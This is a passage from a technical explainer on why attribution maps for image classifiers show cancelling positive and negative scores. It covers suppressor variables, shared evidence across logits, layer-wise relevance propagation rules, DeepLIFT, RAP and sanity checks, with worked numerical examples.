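Correlation can also make a negative weight useful. A suppressor variable is an input that has no statistical relation to the class but still improves the prediction, because it helps to remove noise from another input. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a two-variable case that goes back to a 2014 paper by Stefan Haufe and others. The class *z* is either +1 or −1. One pixel contains the class signal plus a disturbance η, such as glare, and the other contains only the disturbance:

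$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The second pixel alone can't predict the class better than chance. But *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *z*, so a linear model with weights of +1 and −1 is always right. If *z* is 1 and the glare is 50, the attributions with a black baseline are +51 and −50, and the cancellation ratio is 0.990.

These weights are the same as the edge detector's, so a reader can't distinguish the two cases from the weights or the map. The second pixel is a suppressor only because its value is unrelated to the class in the data.

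In practice the two pixels rarely contain exactly the same noise. Suppose the noise in them has standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, a mean of zero and a correlation of *c*. The best linear estimate of the first pixel's noise is then (*cs*₁/*s*₂)*x*₂, and subtracting it gives the model

$$f(x) = x_1 - \frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\,x_2$$

This reduces the variance of the noise from *s*₁² to *s*₁²(1 − *c*²). If the noise is Gaussian, the model is also the best possible classifier, and Wilming and colleagues derive the same weights up to a common scale. With the values from one of their illustrations (*s*₁² = 0.8, *s*₂² = 0.5 and *c* = 0.8), the suppressor's weight is about −1.01, slightly larger in size than that of the only informative pixel. Using the suppressor raises the accuracy from about 87% to 97%. They also point out that a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative input,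 so keeping only the highest-ranked pixels doesn't filter it out.

A suppressor can even get the positive score. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant in which the first input is the target minus the noise and the second is the noise, so the best model adds them. If the target is 1 and the noise is 50, the first input scores −49 and the second +50, so the input with all the information about the target appears to count against it.

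The test for a suppressor needs a set of images rather than a single one. It measures the covariance between each input and the model's output, that is, whether they tend to rise and fall together. For the second pixel in the model above, this is

$$\text{Cov}(x_2, f) = c\,s_1 s_2 - \frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\,s_2^2 = 0$$

The first pixel has a positive covariance with the output. So do both the coin and the wall in the game, even if the network gives the wall a negative weight. Covariance therefore separates the two kinds of correlated input. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies this test to real data on connections between brain regions, because weights tuned for prediction don't directly show how each connection relates to behaviour. The test is harder to apply to photos, where an object can be anywhere,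 so the covariance at one pixel position may not be very informative. Measuring a property such as the overall brightness of the scene is more promising.

Lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the main one can all be suppressors in images, according to Haufe and colleagues. In simulations with known suppressors, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular methods, including SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, failed to identify them as unimportant. The paper adds that the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may differ a lot between applications.

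### Should a map highlight suppressors?

Haufe and colleagues think that, for most purposes, an input should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the class, because people already assume this when they use a map. For example, a radiologist may reject a good network after seeing high scores on tissue unrelated to cancer, even though the network used that tissue only to correct for the brightness of the scan. Similarly, a high score for a patient's sex may look like discrimination when the model was only removing sex-related variation from another measurement.

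The opposing argument is that a map should describe the network, and the network's output does depend on the suppressor. Sundararajan and colleagues made this a requirement for integrated gradients. If the image and the baseline differ in only one input and the outputs differ, that input must have a non-zero score. This conflicts with Haufe and colleagues' requirement that a suppressor score zero. In the model *x*₁ − *x*₂, suppose the first pixel is 0, the second is 50 and the baseline is black. Only the suppressor differs from the baseline, and the output is −50 instead of 0, so integrated gradients must give the suppressor a non-zero score. Removing the suppressor's score from the earlier example would also break completeness, because the remaining score would be +51 while the output is 1.

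Much of the disagreement is about what counts as changing an input. Editing the suppressor pixel alone changes the output, but changing the glare in the scene changes both pixels by the same amount, so the output stays the same. Attribution methods measure the effect of editing the pixel, whereas someone looking for evidence for a class usually has changes to the scene in mind. A map faithful to the network therefore has to keep the suppressor's score, even though that score is not evidence that the pixel is related to the class.

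A different choice of baseline can reconcile the two in the simplest case. If the baseline contains the glare but not the class signal, both of its pixels equal η, and integrated gradients gives *z* to the first pixel and 0 to the second. But choosing this baseline requires knowing what the noise in the particular image looks like. In the analysis by Wilming and colleagues, the methods that gave the suppressor exactly zero all used statistics of the training data, which a network and a single photo don't provide.

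### Evidence that classes share

A pixel can have a large positive or negative score for a class without doing much to distinguish that class from others. If a patch of fur adds 10 to the logit for "cat" and 9 to the logit for "dog", it raises "cat" relative to "dog" by only 1. Similarly, grass might lower both logits by 8, which has no effect on the choice between them.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use this to show how little the gradient of a single logit is tied to the network's predictions. Take any function *g*(*x*) of the image and add it to every logit. The probability of class *i* becomes

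$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

because the factor *e* to the power of *g*(*x*) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. The probabilities are the same for every possible image, and so is the training loss. But the gradient of each logit has changed by the gradient of *g*, which can be anything.

Integrated gradients has the same problem, since adding *g* to every logit changes each pixel's score by that pixel's score for *g*. For example, let *g* be 1,000 times one pixel minus 1,000 times another. If both pixels have the value 1 and the baseline is black, their scores for every class change by +1,000 and −1,000. The net total stays the same, but the two new scores could be much larger than all the others in the map. A logit can therefore have a high cancellation ratio because of a change that doesn't affect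 how the network classifies images.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet. It uses Grad-CAM, which makes coarse heatmaps from a late layer, to locate a soccer ball. After a change to the network that did not affect its probabilities, the heatmaps based on logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image, while those based on probabilities stayed the same.

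Someone altered this network on purpose, and ordinary training might not produce such a *g*. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the gradients of ordinary networks have any recognisable structure when the loss does not require it. They hypothesise that each logit also reflects how typical the image is of its class, so its gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical. They tested this with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 categories. Training that aligned the logits more closely with the distribution of real images made the gradients more structured and informative, and reducing the alignment made them less so. The extra training objective lowered the accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%. If the hypothesis is right, a logit map partly shows what makes the image a typical photo of a cat, including features that it shares with photos of dogs.

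The usual response to this problem is to explain the difference between two logits, such as "cat" minus "dog". Any function added to both logits cancels in the difference. For integrated gradients and Shapley values, the resulting map is the map for "cat" minus the map for "dog", as long as both use the same baseline. In the example below, the ear is the only part that raises one logit and lowers the other.

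| Part of the image | Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" | Score for "cat" minus "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | +10 | +9 | +1 |
| Grass | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Pointed ear | +3 | −1 | +4 |
| Net total | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Gross total | 21 | 18 | 5 |
| Cancellation ratio | 0.76 | 1 | 0 |

Comparing the gross totals in this way is a good test for shared evidence. The cancellation shrinks in the difference map if it comes from scores that are similar for both classes, but not if it comes from real evidence on both sides. In the photo of a dog and a cat, the cancellation can even grow, because the dog may lower the "cat" logit as well as raise the "dog" logit.

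The difference map loses information too. The fur gets only +1, although it may be the main reason the network didn't choose "truck", and the map for "cat" minus "truck" would look quite different. We also can't tell from a score of +1 whether the pixel raised "cat" by 10 and "dog" by 9, or left "cat" unchanged and lowered "dog" by 1. Someone also has to choose the second class, such as the strongest competitor, which Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) used in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* when they measured how switching off parts of a network affected its decision.

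Explaining the logarithm of the probability avoids having to pick a competitor. Its gradient is the gradient of the chosen logit minus the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j$$

The added function disappears here as well. But when the network is almost certain of "cat", the weighted average nearly equals the gradient for "cat", so their difference is close to zero. This is the same levelling-off as in the fireboat photo, and integrated gradients avoids it here too.

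### Gradients that fluctuate from pixel to pixel

The fifth cause depends less on the image's content. In a network with ReLU units, the output consists of linear pieces. The gradient is constant within each piece and jumps where a unit switches on or off, so two nearly identical images can have very different gradients even if their outputs are almost equal. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) found that the gradients of plain feedforward networks look more and more like white noise as layers are added. Residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, greatly reduce this effect. The paper is about why deep networks are hard to train, but attribution methods use the same gradients, and if a gradient's sign is close to random, the sign of gradient times input is too.

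Striding can create a regular pattern of opposite signs. A filter with a stride of 2 moves two pixels at a time, so it applies different weights to odd and even pixels. For example, a filter with the weights +1, −1 and +1 might move along a row of pixels, with the network adding up the results from all positions to give its output. With a stride of 1, each pixel away from the ends of the row passes under all three weights and has a gradient of +1 − 1 + 1 = 1. With a stride of 2, every other pixel passes only under the −1, while the pixels between them pass under both +1 weights. The gradients then alternate between −1 and +2, whatever the pixel values are.

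Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block, makes gradients patchy in another way. If a block contains 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50, the whole gradient goes to the 0.51 and the other three values get none. Raising one of them to 0.52 moves the whole gradient to that value, though the block's output changes by only 0.01.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, conclude that such rapid variation often contaminates the gradients that attribution methods rely on. Filtering it out improved those methods consistently. The best cut-off differed between architectures, which suggests that network design is partly responsible.

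This variation may not all be meaningless. Smilkov and colleagues considered the possibility that the scattered pixels really are important to the network's decision. Kim and colleagues tested this by replacing the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixels. The patch had no connection to the class, and test accuracy did not change significantly, yet the gradients in the patch were not zero. Kim and colleagues conclude that gradient maps can be inaccurate. They argue that the network doesn't filter out irrelevant features, because a ReLU unit passes on any positive signal, useful or not.

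A non-zero gradient means that the output responds to small changes in the patch, so the map is accurate about the network's sensitivity. Readers will misinterpret it only if they take sensitivity to mean relevance to the class, much as with suppressors. Kim and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't show that all noise in gradient maps comes from irrelevant features.

One can test for fluctuating gradients by adding faint noise to the photo, or shifting it by one pixel, and computing the map again. Scores that come from random fluctuation should change a lot, and often change sign, even though the network's output barely changes. After a shift, the positive and negative scores along a real edge should move with the edge, while a pattern due to striding should stay fixed to the pixel grid.

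### Vision transformers

Vision transformers cut the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and mix information between patches with weights that they compute from the image itself. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, show that this adds another source of unstable gradients. Apart from a constant, each layer multiplies its input *X* by a matrix *L*(*X*) that depends on the input. By the product rule, its derivative has two parts:

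$$D F(X) = L(X) + \big(D L(X)(\cdot)\big)X$$

The layer applied the matrix *L*(*X*) to this image. The other part of the gradient, which Wróbel and colleagues call operator variation, measures how the matrix would change if the image changed slightly. It can dominate the gradient even when the matrix is nearly constant. For example, a layer might multiply a single input *x* by 1 + 0.01 sin(1000*x*). The multiplier always lies between 0.99 and 1.01, so the output is within 1% of *x*. But near *x* = 1, the operator variation swings between about −10 and +10, and the gradient between about −9 and +11. Integrated gradients averages out these swings only if it takes enough steps to follow them.

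Transformers also produce grid-like patterns along patch boundaries. According to Wróbel and colleagues, these patterns are fairly stable from one image to the next, so random fluctuation doesn't explain them. Their method leaves out the operator variation and then averages the rest over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, which suppresses patterns that don't move with the content.

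They compared methods on four vision transformers by checking whether the highest score in each map fell inside the correct object. Gradient times input scored between 30.0% and 33.3%, integrated gradients between 31.7% and 39.9%, and their own method between 51.3% and 65.8%. The gain can't be credited only to removing the operator variation, because their method also averages over the altered copies. The test also checks the location of the highest score, not its sign, so it doesn't show how much of the cancellation in transformer maps comes from operator variation.

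## How do attribution methods handle cancellation inside the network, and at what cost?

Positive and negative contributions cancel at hidden neurons as well as at the output, for instance wherever a filter computes a difference. Methods that pass the output score backwards through the network therefore have to handle cancellation at every layer. Several rules keep the scores from growing too large. The rules that discard negative contributions produce the cleanest maps, but those maps can look nearly the same for every class.

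### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Sebastian Bach and others introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. It starts with the logit of the chosen class and passes it back one layer at a time. The amount that arrives at a neuron is the neuron's relevance. Each neuron then divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If input *i* has activity *aᵢ* and weight *wᵢⱼ*, it contributes *zᵢⱼ* = *aᵢwᵢⱼ* to neuron *j*, and its own relevance is

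$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

An input usually feeds several neurons, so the outer sum adds the relevance it receives from each. If we ignore bias terms, each neuron's shares add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer and the pixel scores add up to the logit.

Suppose a neuron computes the edge detector's sum, 100 − 99 = 1, and has a relevance of 1. The first pixel gets 100/1 = +100 and the second gets −99/1 = −99. Gradient times input gave the same scores. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows that the two methods are equivalent throughout a network with ReLU units.

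Now suppose the contributions are +100 and −99.99, which sum to 0.01, but the neuron still has a relevance of 1 because later layers respond to it very strongly. The first pixel gets 100/0.01 = +10,000 and the second gets −9,999. If the rest of the network is linear, the pixels' effects are as large as these scores, because a relevance of 1 at an output of 0.01 means that the logit changes by 100 for every unit of the neuron's output. Still, a single neuron like this can produce scores so large that they hide everything else in the map.

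### Rules that limit the scores

The epsilon rule adds a constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum. With ε = 1, the edge detector's pixels get 100/2 = +50 and −99/2 = −49.5. These add up to 0.5, so half the relevance is lost. In the case with a sum of 0.01, the scores are +99.01 and −99.00, and 99% of the relevance is lost. The rule shrinks both scores by the same factor, so the cancellation ratio at the neuron doesn't change. In practice, ε is usually tiny and only prevents division by zero.

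The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions as separate groups:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-}\right) R_j$$

Here *z*⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and *z*⁻ is the same for negative contributions. The positive group gets α times the neuron's relevance, and the negative group gets −β times that relevance. Setting α − β = 1 preserves the total. With α = 2 and β = 1, the pixels get +2 and −1.

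The positive and negative sides would also get +2 and −1 if their contributions were +100 and −99.99, or +100 and −1. The user's choice of α and β sets the cancellation ratio at such a neuron (0.67 here), regardless of the actual contributions. This avoids huge scores but discards the information about how closely the two sides matched.

With α = 1 and β = 0, negative contributions get no relevance and the pixels score +1 and 0. Excitation backpropagation is the same positive-only rule, and deep Taylor decomposition uses it for layers that follow a ReLU.

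A fourth option, the gamma rule, multiplies the positive weights by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance. With γ = 0.25, the contributions become +125 and −99, and the scores are +4.8 and −3.8. The gamma rule is the same as the basic rule when γ is zero and approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows.

### DeepLIFT and RevealCancel

DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network. Its simpler rule, Rescale, works like the basic LRP rule but uses the difference between each neuron's activity on the image and on the baseline. Rescale can miss a pixel whose effects along two routes cancel.

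A network can compute the smaller of two pixel values as *x*₁ − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂). For pixels of 3 and 2 and a black baseline, the output is 3 − ReLU(3 − 2) = 2. Rescale splits the ReLU unit's output of 1 into +3 for the first pixel and −2 for the second. The network subtracts this output, so the shares become −3 and +2. The first pixel also contributes +3 directly, so its final score is 3 − 3 = 0, while the second pixel's is 2. The first pixel looks irrelevant, although blacking it out would lower the output from 2 to 0.

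RevealCancel is an alternative rule for ReLU units. It calculates Shapley values for two players, the positive contributions as a group and the negative contributions as a group:

- Adding +3 first raises the unit's output from 0 to 3. Adding it after −2 raises the output from 0 to 1. The average is +2.
- Adding −2 first leaves the output at 0. Adding it after +3 lowers the output from 3 to 1. The average is −1.

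The unit's output of 1 now splits into +2 from the first pixel and −1 from the second. Subtracting these from the pixels' direct contributions of 3 and 0 gives 3 − 2 = 1 for the first pixel and 0 − (−1) = 1 for the second, so both get credit.

RevealCancel exposes contributions that would otherwise have cancelled, so it may not shrink the scores much. The table shows each rule applied to a ReLU neuron with a relevance of 1 and a baseline of zero.

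| Rule | Scores for +100 and −99 | Cancellation ratio | Scores for +100 and −99.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP, or Rescale | +100 and −99 | 0.995 | +10,000 and −9,999 |
| Epsilon (ε = 1) | +50 and −49.5 | 0.995 | +99.01 and −99.00 |
| RevealCancel | +50.5 and −49.5 | 0.990 | +5,000.5 and −4,999.5 |
| Gamma (γ = 0.25) | +4.8 and −3.8 | 0.88 | +5.0 and −4.0 |
| Alpha-beta (2 and 1) | +2 and −1 | 0.67 | +2 and −1 |
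| Positive-only | +1 and 0 | 0 | +1 and 0 |

### Whose contribution is it?

Every rule in the table except the epsilon rule preserves the total, so we can't use completeness to choose between them. Deng and colleagues compare them using a Taylor expansion, which rewrites a function as a sum of simple terms around the baseline. Each term involves either one input or a product of several.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, illustrate this with a model that recognises a study room:

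$$f = 3\,x_{\text{book}} + 2\,x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}$$

Each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if not. The 3 depends on the book alone, and the 2 depends on all three objects together. Shapley values split the joint term equally, so the book gets 3⅔ and the desk and lamp get ⅔ each. Occlusion again counts the joint term in full for each of the three objects, so its scores add up to 9 for an output of 5.

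Deng and colleagues propose that an attribution method should credit each input with all the terms that depend on it alone, divide each joint term only among the inputs involved, and make those shares add up to the whole term. Shapley values, integrated gradients and Rescale meet these requirements. The requirements leave open how to split a joint term, so Rescale's attributions of 0 and 2 and RevealCancel's 1 and 1 are both acceptable for the same network.

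The 2021 paper shows that RevealCancel, the alpha-beta rule and the positive-only rule share a form and differ only in how they split the change in a neuron's output, Δ*y*, into a positive part and a negative part. All three then divide each part among the inputs of the same sign, in proportion to their contributions.

| Rule | Positive part | Negative part | For +100 and −99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RevealCancel | Shapley value of the positive group | Shapley value of the negative group | 50.5 and −49.5 |
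| Alpha-beta | αΔ*y* | −βΔ*y* | 2 and −1 |
| Positive-only | Δ*y* | 0 | 1 and 0 |

RevealCancel measures how the neuron responds to each group, and it meets the requirement on how terms are assigned to inputs. The positive-only rule violates this requirement by giving the negative inputs' terms to the positive inputs. In the edge detector, the first pixel's own term is +100, but the rule scores it 100 − 99 = 1 because it adds the second pixel's entire effect. The alpha-beta rule mixes the terms similarly. Deng and colleagues conclude that neither rule is suitable for attribution.

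This analysis applies only to smooth approximations of ReLU networks, because the networks themselves have kinks where a Taylor expansion doesn't exist. The results for DeepLIFT concern one layer at a time, and dividing contributions fairly at each layer doesn't guarantee the same result as dividing them fairly across the whole network.

### Methods that rebalance the signs

Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019), in *Relative Attributing Propagation*, criticise the alpha-beta rule for a different reason. For a photo of a dog, they passed back only the positive contributions and then only the negative ones. Both maps highlighted the same parts of the dog, because a very active neuron tends to get a large share of both the positive and the negative relevance. If it receives a lot of positive relevance from one neuron in the next layer and a lot of negative relevance from another, its total may be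 near zero even though it strongly affected both neurons. When they combined the two maps, most of the relevance cancelled, and positive and negative pixels appeared side by side.

Relative Attributing Propagation (RAP) ranks neurons by the size of their influence. In the layer before the output, it replaces the contributions with their absolute values and rescales them to keep the total. In each earlier layer, it divides a neuron's relevance among the positive inputs and gives the negative inputs an extra amount that depends on the size of their contributions. It then subtracts an equal amount from every active neuron to restore the total.

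For example, suppose a neuron with a relevance of 1 has contributions of +100 and −99, plus a third active input whose weight is zero. The first input gets 1 and the second gets 99/199, or about 0.497, so the total is 0.497 too high. Subtracting a third of this excess from each input leaves scores of +0.834, +0.332 and −0.166. The input that lowered the neuron's sum by 99 has a positive score, and the only negative score goes to the input that contributed nothing.

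A negative score in a RAP map means the pixel had little influence compared with other pixels, not that it was evidence against the class.

Nam and colleagues tested RAP on the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and report that it clearly beat existing methods on all three of their measures. Two of these measure how well the positive scores fit inside the object's outline. The third alters the image region by region, in order of score, and records how the prediction changes. RAP has a built-in advantage on the first two because its subtraction step pushes weakly relevant background below zero. If a network relied on the background, its map should score worse on them.

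Nam and Lee (2022), in *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation*, then developed a method that depends more on the class. The paper later appeared in a journal as *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation With Attribution Equilibrium*. They left RAP out of their comparison because its maps don't distinguish between classes.

Attribution Equilibrium starts from a coarse map at a late layer, like Grad-CAM's but with negative values kept. It scales the positive and negative scores separately until their totals have the same size. If the dog in a photo has +9 and the cat has −7, they become +16 and −16, up to a common factor. The user can then multiply the positive scores by a number γ between 1 and 2 (unrelated to the gamma rule). The method passes both sets of scores back through the absolute values of the weights and, as in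 RAP, subtracts an equal amount from all active neurons.

With γ = 1, the positive and negative scores cancel completely at the start for any photo, so their balance in the finished map does not indicate how close the network's decision was.

Nam and Lee checked how often the highest score fell inside the correct object, for classes the network had predicted. With VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photos with labelled objects, their method succeeded in 95.8% of cases and Grad-CAM in 94.5%. On the difficult images the figures were 92.3% and 92.4%. The methods differed more clearly in compactness. Theirs gave positive scores to only 12.4% of the pixels, and Grad-CAM to 77.2%. When they tested the method's parts on VGG-16, adding the subtraction step alone raised the accuracy from 83.9% to 87.2%. The remaining parts added nothing on the full set of images but helped slightly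 on the difficult ones.

Nam and Lee also argue that tests which delete the highest-scoring pixels are misleading. In a photo of a guenon monkey, deleting 4,000 pixels chosen by LRP changed the prediction to "stingray", and deleting random pixels changed it to "shower cap". Deleting the compact patch of face chosen by RAP or by their own method left the prediction unchanged. Nam and Lee infer that scattered damage disrupts a network's predictions more than damage in one place. That is plausible, since deleting random pixels also changed the prediction. But the network still recognised the monkey without the pixels their method ranked highest, and deleting the most important pixels should make that difficult. They prefer to insert the top pixels into a blank image, and on this test the network's accuracy rose faster with their method than with the others.

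### Why positive-only rules lose track of the class

The positive-only rule can misassign credit, but a more serious problem is that its result depends less and less on where the relevance started as the rule passes it back through many layers. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) explains why.

Suppose a network has two neurons per layer and, under the positive-only rule, each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other neuron in that layer. The relevance for "dog" starts entirely on the left neuron, and the relevance for "cat" starts entirely on the right.

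| Layers passed | "Dog": left and right | "Cat": left and right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.48 and 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.50016 and 0.49984 | 0.49984 and 0.50016 |

After five layers, the two maps are practically identical. Each layer averages the relevance a bit more, and the rule can't undo the averaging because no share is ever negative.

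Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the last layers, which decide the predicted class, can only change the map's scale or flip its sign. Drawing the heatmap then removes the scale.

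Fully connected layers meet the conditions of the proof. In convolutional layers, each filter covers only a small area, so the averaging spreads more slowly and some coarse information about location can survive.

Negative shares can prevent this convergence. Suppose each neuron in the small network has one positive input, directly below it, and one negative input. With α = 2 and β = 1, "dog" starts at 1 and 0, then becomes +2 and −1, then +5 and −4, and reaches +122 and −121 after five layers. "Cat" reaches −121 and +122. The two classes stay far apart, but the gross total grows from 1 to 243 while the net total stays at 1. Here, removing the cancellation conflicts with keeping the class information.

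Real networks are less clear-cut than this example. Sixt and colleagues found that the alpha-beta rule still converges with α = 2 and β = 1, even though it uses negative shares. A likely reason is that the positive and negative contributions both lead back to the same active neurons, as Nam and colleagues saw in the dog photo, so subtracting one from the other leaves a similar pattern for every class. With α = 5 and β = 4, the convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50. Large enough values of α and β prevent convergence but make the maps noisy.

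### Which methods pass?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* introduced a test for this kind of failure. The test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first, and recomputes the map after each step. The predictions become meaningless, so a map that explains them should change too. Guided backpropagation, which passes back gradients but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, failed this test.

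Sixt and colleagues applied the test to more methods, using 200 images, and added two other tests. One compares the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The other puts two sets of random relevance into a late layer, passes both back through the network, and measures how similar they become.

Guided backpropagation, deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation, RectGrad (which passes back only the strongest positive contributions), PatternAttribution and most versions of LRP failed. Their maps for the correct class and a random class scored very close to 1 on a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical. The methods that passed, including DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SHAP don't have the convergence problem, because they use ordinary gradients or only the network's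 outputs.

DeepLIFT passed even though it separates positive and negative contributions, because its rule for linear layers lets relevance change sign at a negative weight. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange and kept the two signs apart throughout the backward pass, DeepLIFT converged as well, so separating the signs is harmless as long as they can still interact.

They didn't test RAP, but apart from its equal subtraction, it also divides relevance using shares that are never negative, so the same argument probably applies. Attribution Equilibrium also uses such shares, and the differences between its maps for different classes may come mainly from the coarse map it starts from. Nam and Lee show examples in which randomising the weights changes their maps a lot, but a change in the starting map could cause this even if the finer detail stayed the same.

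Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, compared pairs of methods that differ only in how they treat negative values. They tested them with VGG-16 on photos that each contain several kinds of object. They measured how strongly the map for the most likely class correlated with the map for the least likely one. They also checked how often the highest score fell inside the right object, first using a separate map for each class and then using the top class's map for every object. If the maps depend on the class, accuracy should drop when the top class's map is used for every object.

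| Method | Negative values | Correlation between classes | Accuracy with each class's own map | Accuracy with the top class's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | Removed | 0.99 | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Plain gradient | Kept | 0.44 | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| RectGrad | Removed | 0.99 | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| RectGrad, modified | Kept | 0.72 | 59.5% | 53.8% |
| LRP, positive-only | Removed | 0.99 | 50.6% | 50.0% |
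| LRP, basic rule | Kept | 0.59 | 51.1% | 44.2% |
| Grad-CAM, modified | Made positive | 0.69 | 60.4% | 58.1% |
| Grad-CAM | Kept until the end | 0.03 | 74.1% | 48.9% |

In all four pairs, keeping the negative values made the maps depend more on the class. Because little else changed within each pair, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of unrelated methods. But keeping the negative values was not enough to make a good map. Khakzar and colleagues note that plain gradients and the other unmodified propagation methods still gave similar maps for different classes on many images.

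The Grad-CAM pair shows that the problem can also occur without passing scores back through many layers. Grad-CAM adds up contributions from many channels, each of which detects a different feature. Suppose two channels contribute +5 and −4 to "dog" at some location, and −5 and +4 to "cat". With the signs kept, the sums are +1 and −1. With absolute values, both sums are 9, so the map shows only that the location contains strong features. The related methods FullGrad and Grad-CAM++ also remove signs before adding, and their correlations between classes were 0.48 and 0.37.

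### Replies to the criticism

Defenders of LRP have proposed using different rules in different layers. A composite version applies the basic rule to the final fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues found that randomising the weights of VGG-16 changed the composite version's maps, but mostly by brightening or dimming whole areas while leaving the fine detail inside them unchanged. On ResNet-50, the composite version still converged.

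Contrastive LRP subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen one, which makes the result more specific to that class. In the small network above, however, the "dog" and "cat" maps are large and nearly equal after five layers. Subtracting the "cat" map from the "dog" map leaves only +0.00032 and −0.00032, which the program then scales up to full brightness. Sixt and colleagues object that the subtraction does not remove the underlying convergence.

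Other researchers question the randomisation test itself. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) reports that Binder and others showed that the test ranks methods differently from tests that cover up parts of the image. They also showed that randomising a network from the last layer down tends to preserve the scale of the activations, so the most active neurons still dominate the map. A map that barely changes after randomisation may therefore partly reflect the design of the test. This objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why the same trained network gets nearly identical maps for two different classes.

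Zheng and colleagues accept that the maps barely change when the network is randomised, but offer another explanation, which doesn't require many layers. They consider a network with one hidden layer and random weights that point equally in all directions. An image activates only the units whose weights point roughly towards it. The plain gradient adds up these units' weights, some with a positive sign and some with a negative one, so they largely cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only those with a positive sign. The parts of these weights perpendicular to the image average out, leaving approximately the image itself, so another set of random weights would give the same picture.

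On this view, the map shows which information from the image took part in the decision, not a score for each pixel. The proof covers only very simple random networks, but Zheng and colleagues report experiments in which their theory predicted these methods' behaviour better than earlier theories did. If they are right, positive-only maps may still help show what passed through the network. But they aren't attribution maps in the usual sense, because they can't show how much a pixel raised or lowered the logit.

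Sixt and colleagues concede that ignoring the later layers may not matter much in some applications, such as predicting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, where local details are enough and the image contains no conflicting evidence. They also suggest that researchers overlooked the problem for so long because the standard test images mostly show a single object. In a photo of a dog and a cat, a positive-only map is likely to highlight both animals, whichever class it is meant to explain.

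## Why do attribution maps become harder to read as images become more complex?

A photo of a dog and a cat is still a fairly simple image. A street scene can contain dozens of cars, signs, windows and people, and its map is usually much harder to read. The word "complexity" can refer to three different things here:

- Image complexity is how much an image contains, such as objects, clutter, texture and fine detail.
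- Reasoning complexity is how many parts of the image, and which combinations of them, the network's decision depends on.
- Map complexity is how widely and irregularly the attributions spread over the pixels.

The complexity of an image can differ from the complexity of the network's reasoning about it. A network might recognise horses in busy photos purely from a photographer's watermark, which is simple reasoning. A black image with two white boxes is very simple, but a network that answers "yes" only if both boxes are present has to combine two regions. In either case, a noisy attribution method can scatter scores over the whole image, so a messy map is weak evidence that the network's reasoning was complex.

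### Measuring the image

The most direct way to measure image complexity is to ask people. *Simplicity in Complexity* (Shen, Nath and colleagues, 2024) predicts complexity ratings for collections of photos and art, where 10 to 26 people rated each image, from two counts. One program counted all the distinct segments in an image, including small parts of objects, and another counted the objects it could name. The prediction is a weighted sum of the square roots of the two counts, so going from 4 objects to 9 adds as much predicted complexity as going from 81 to 100.

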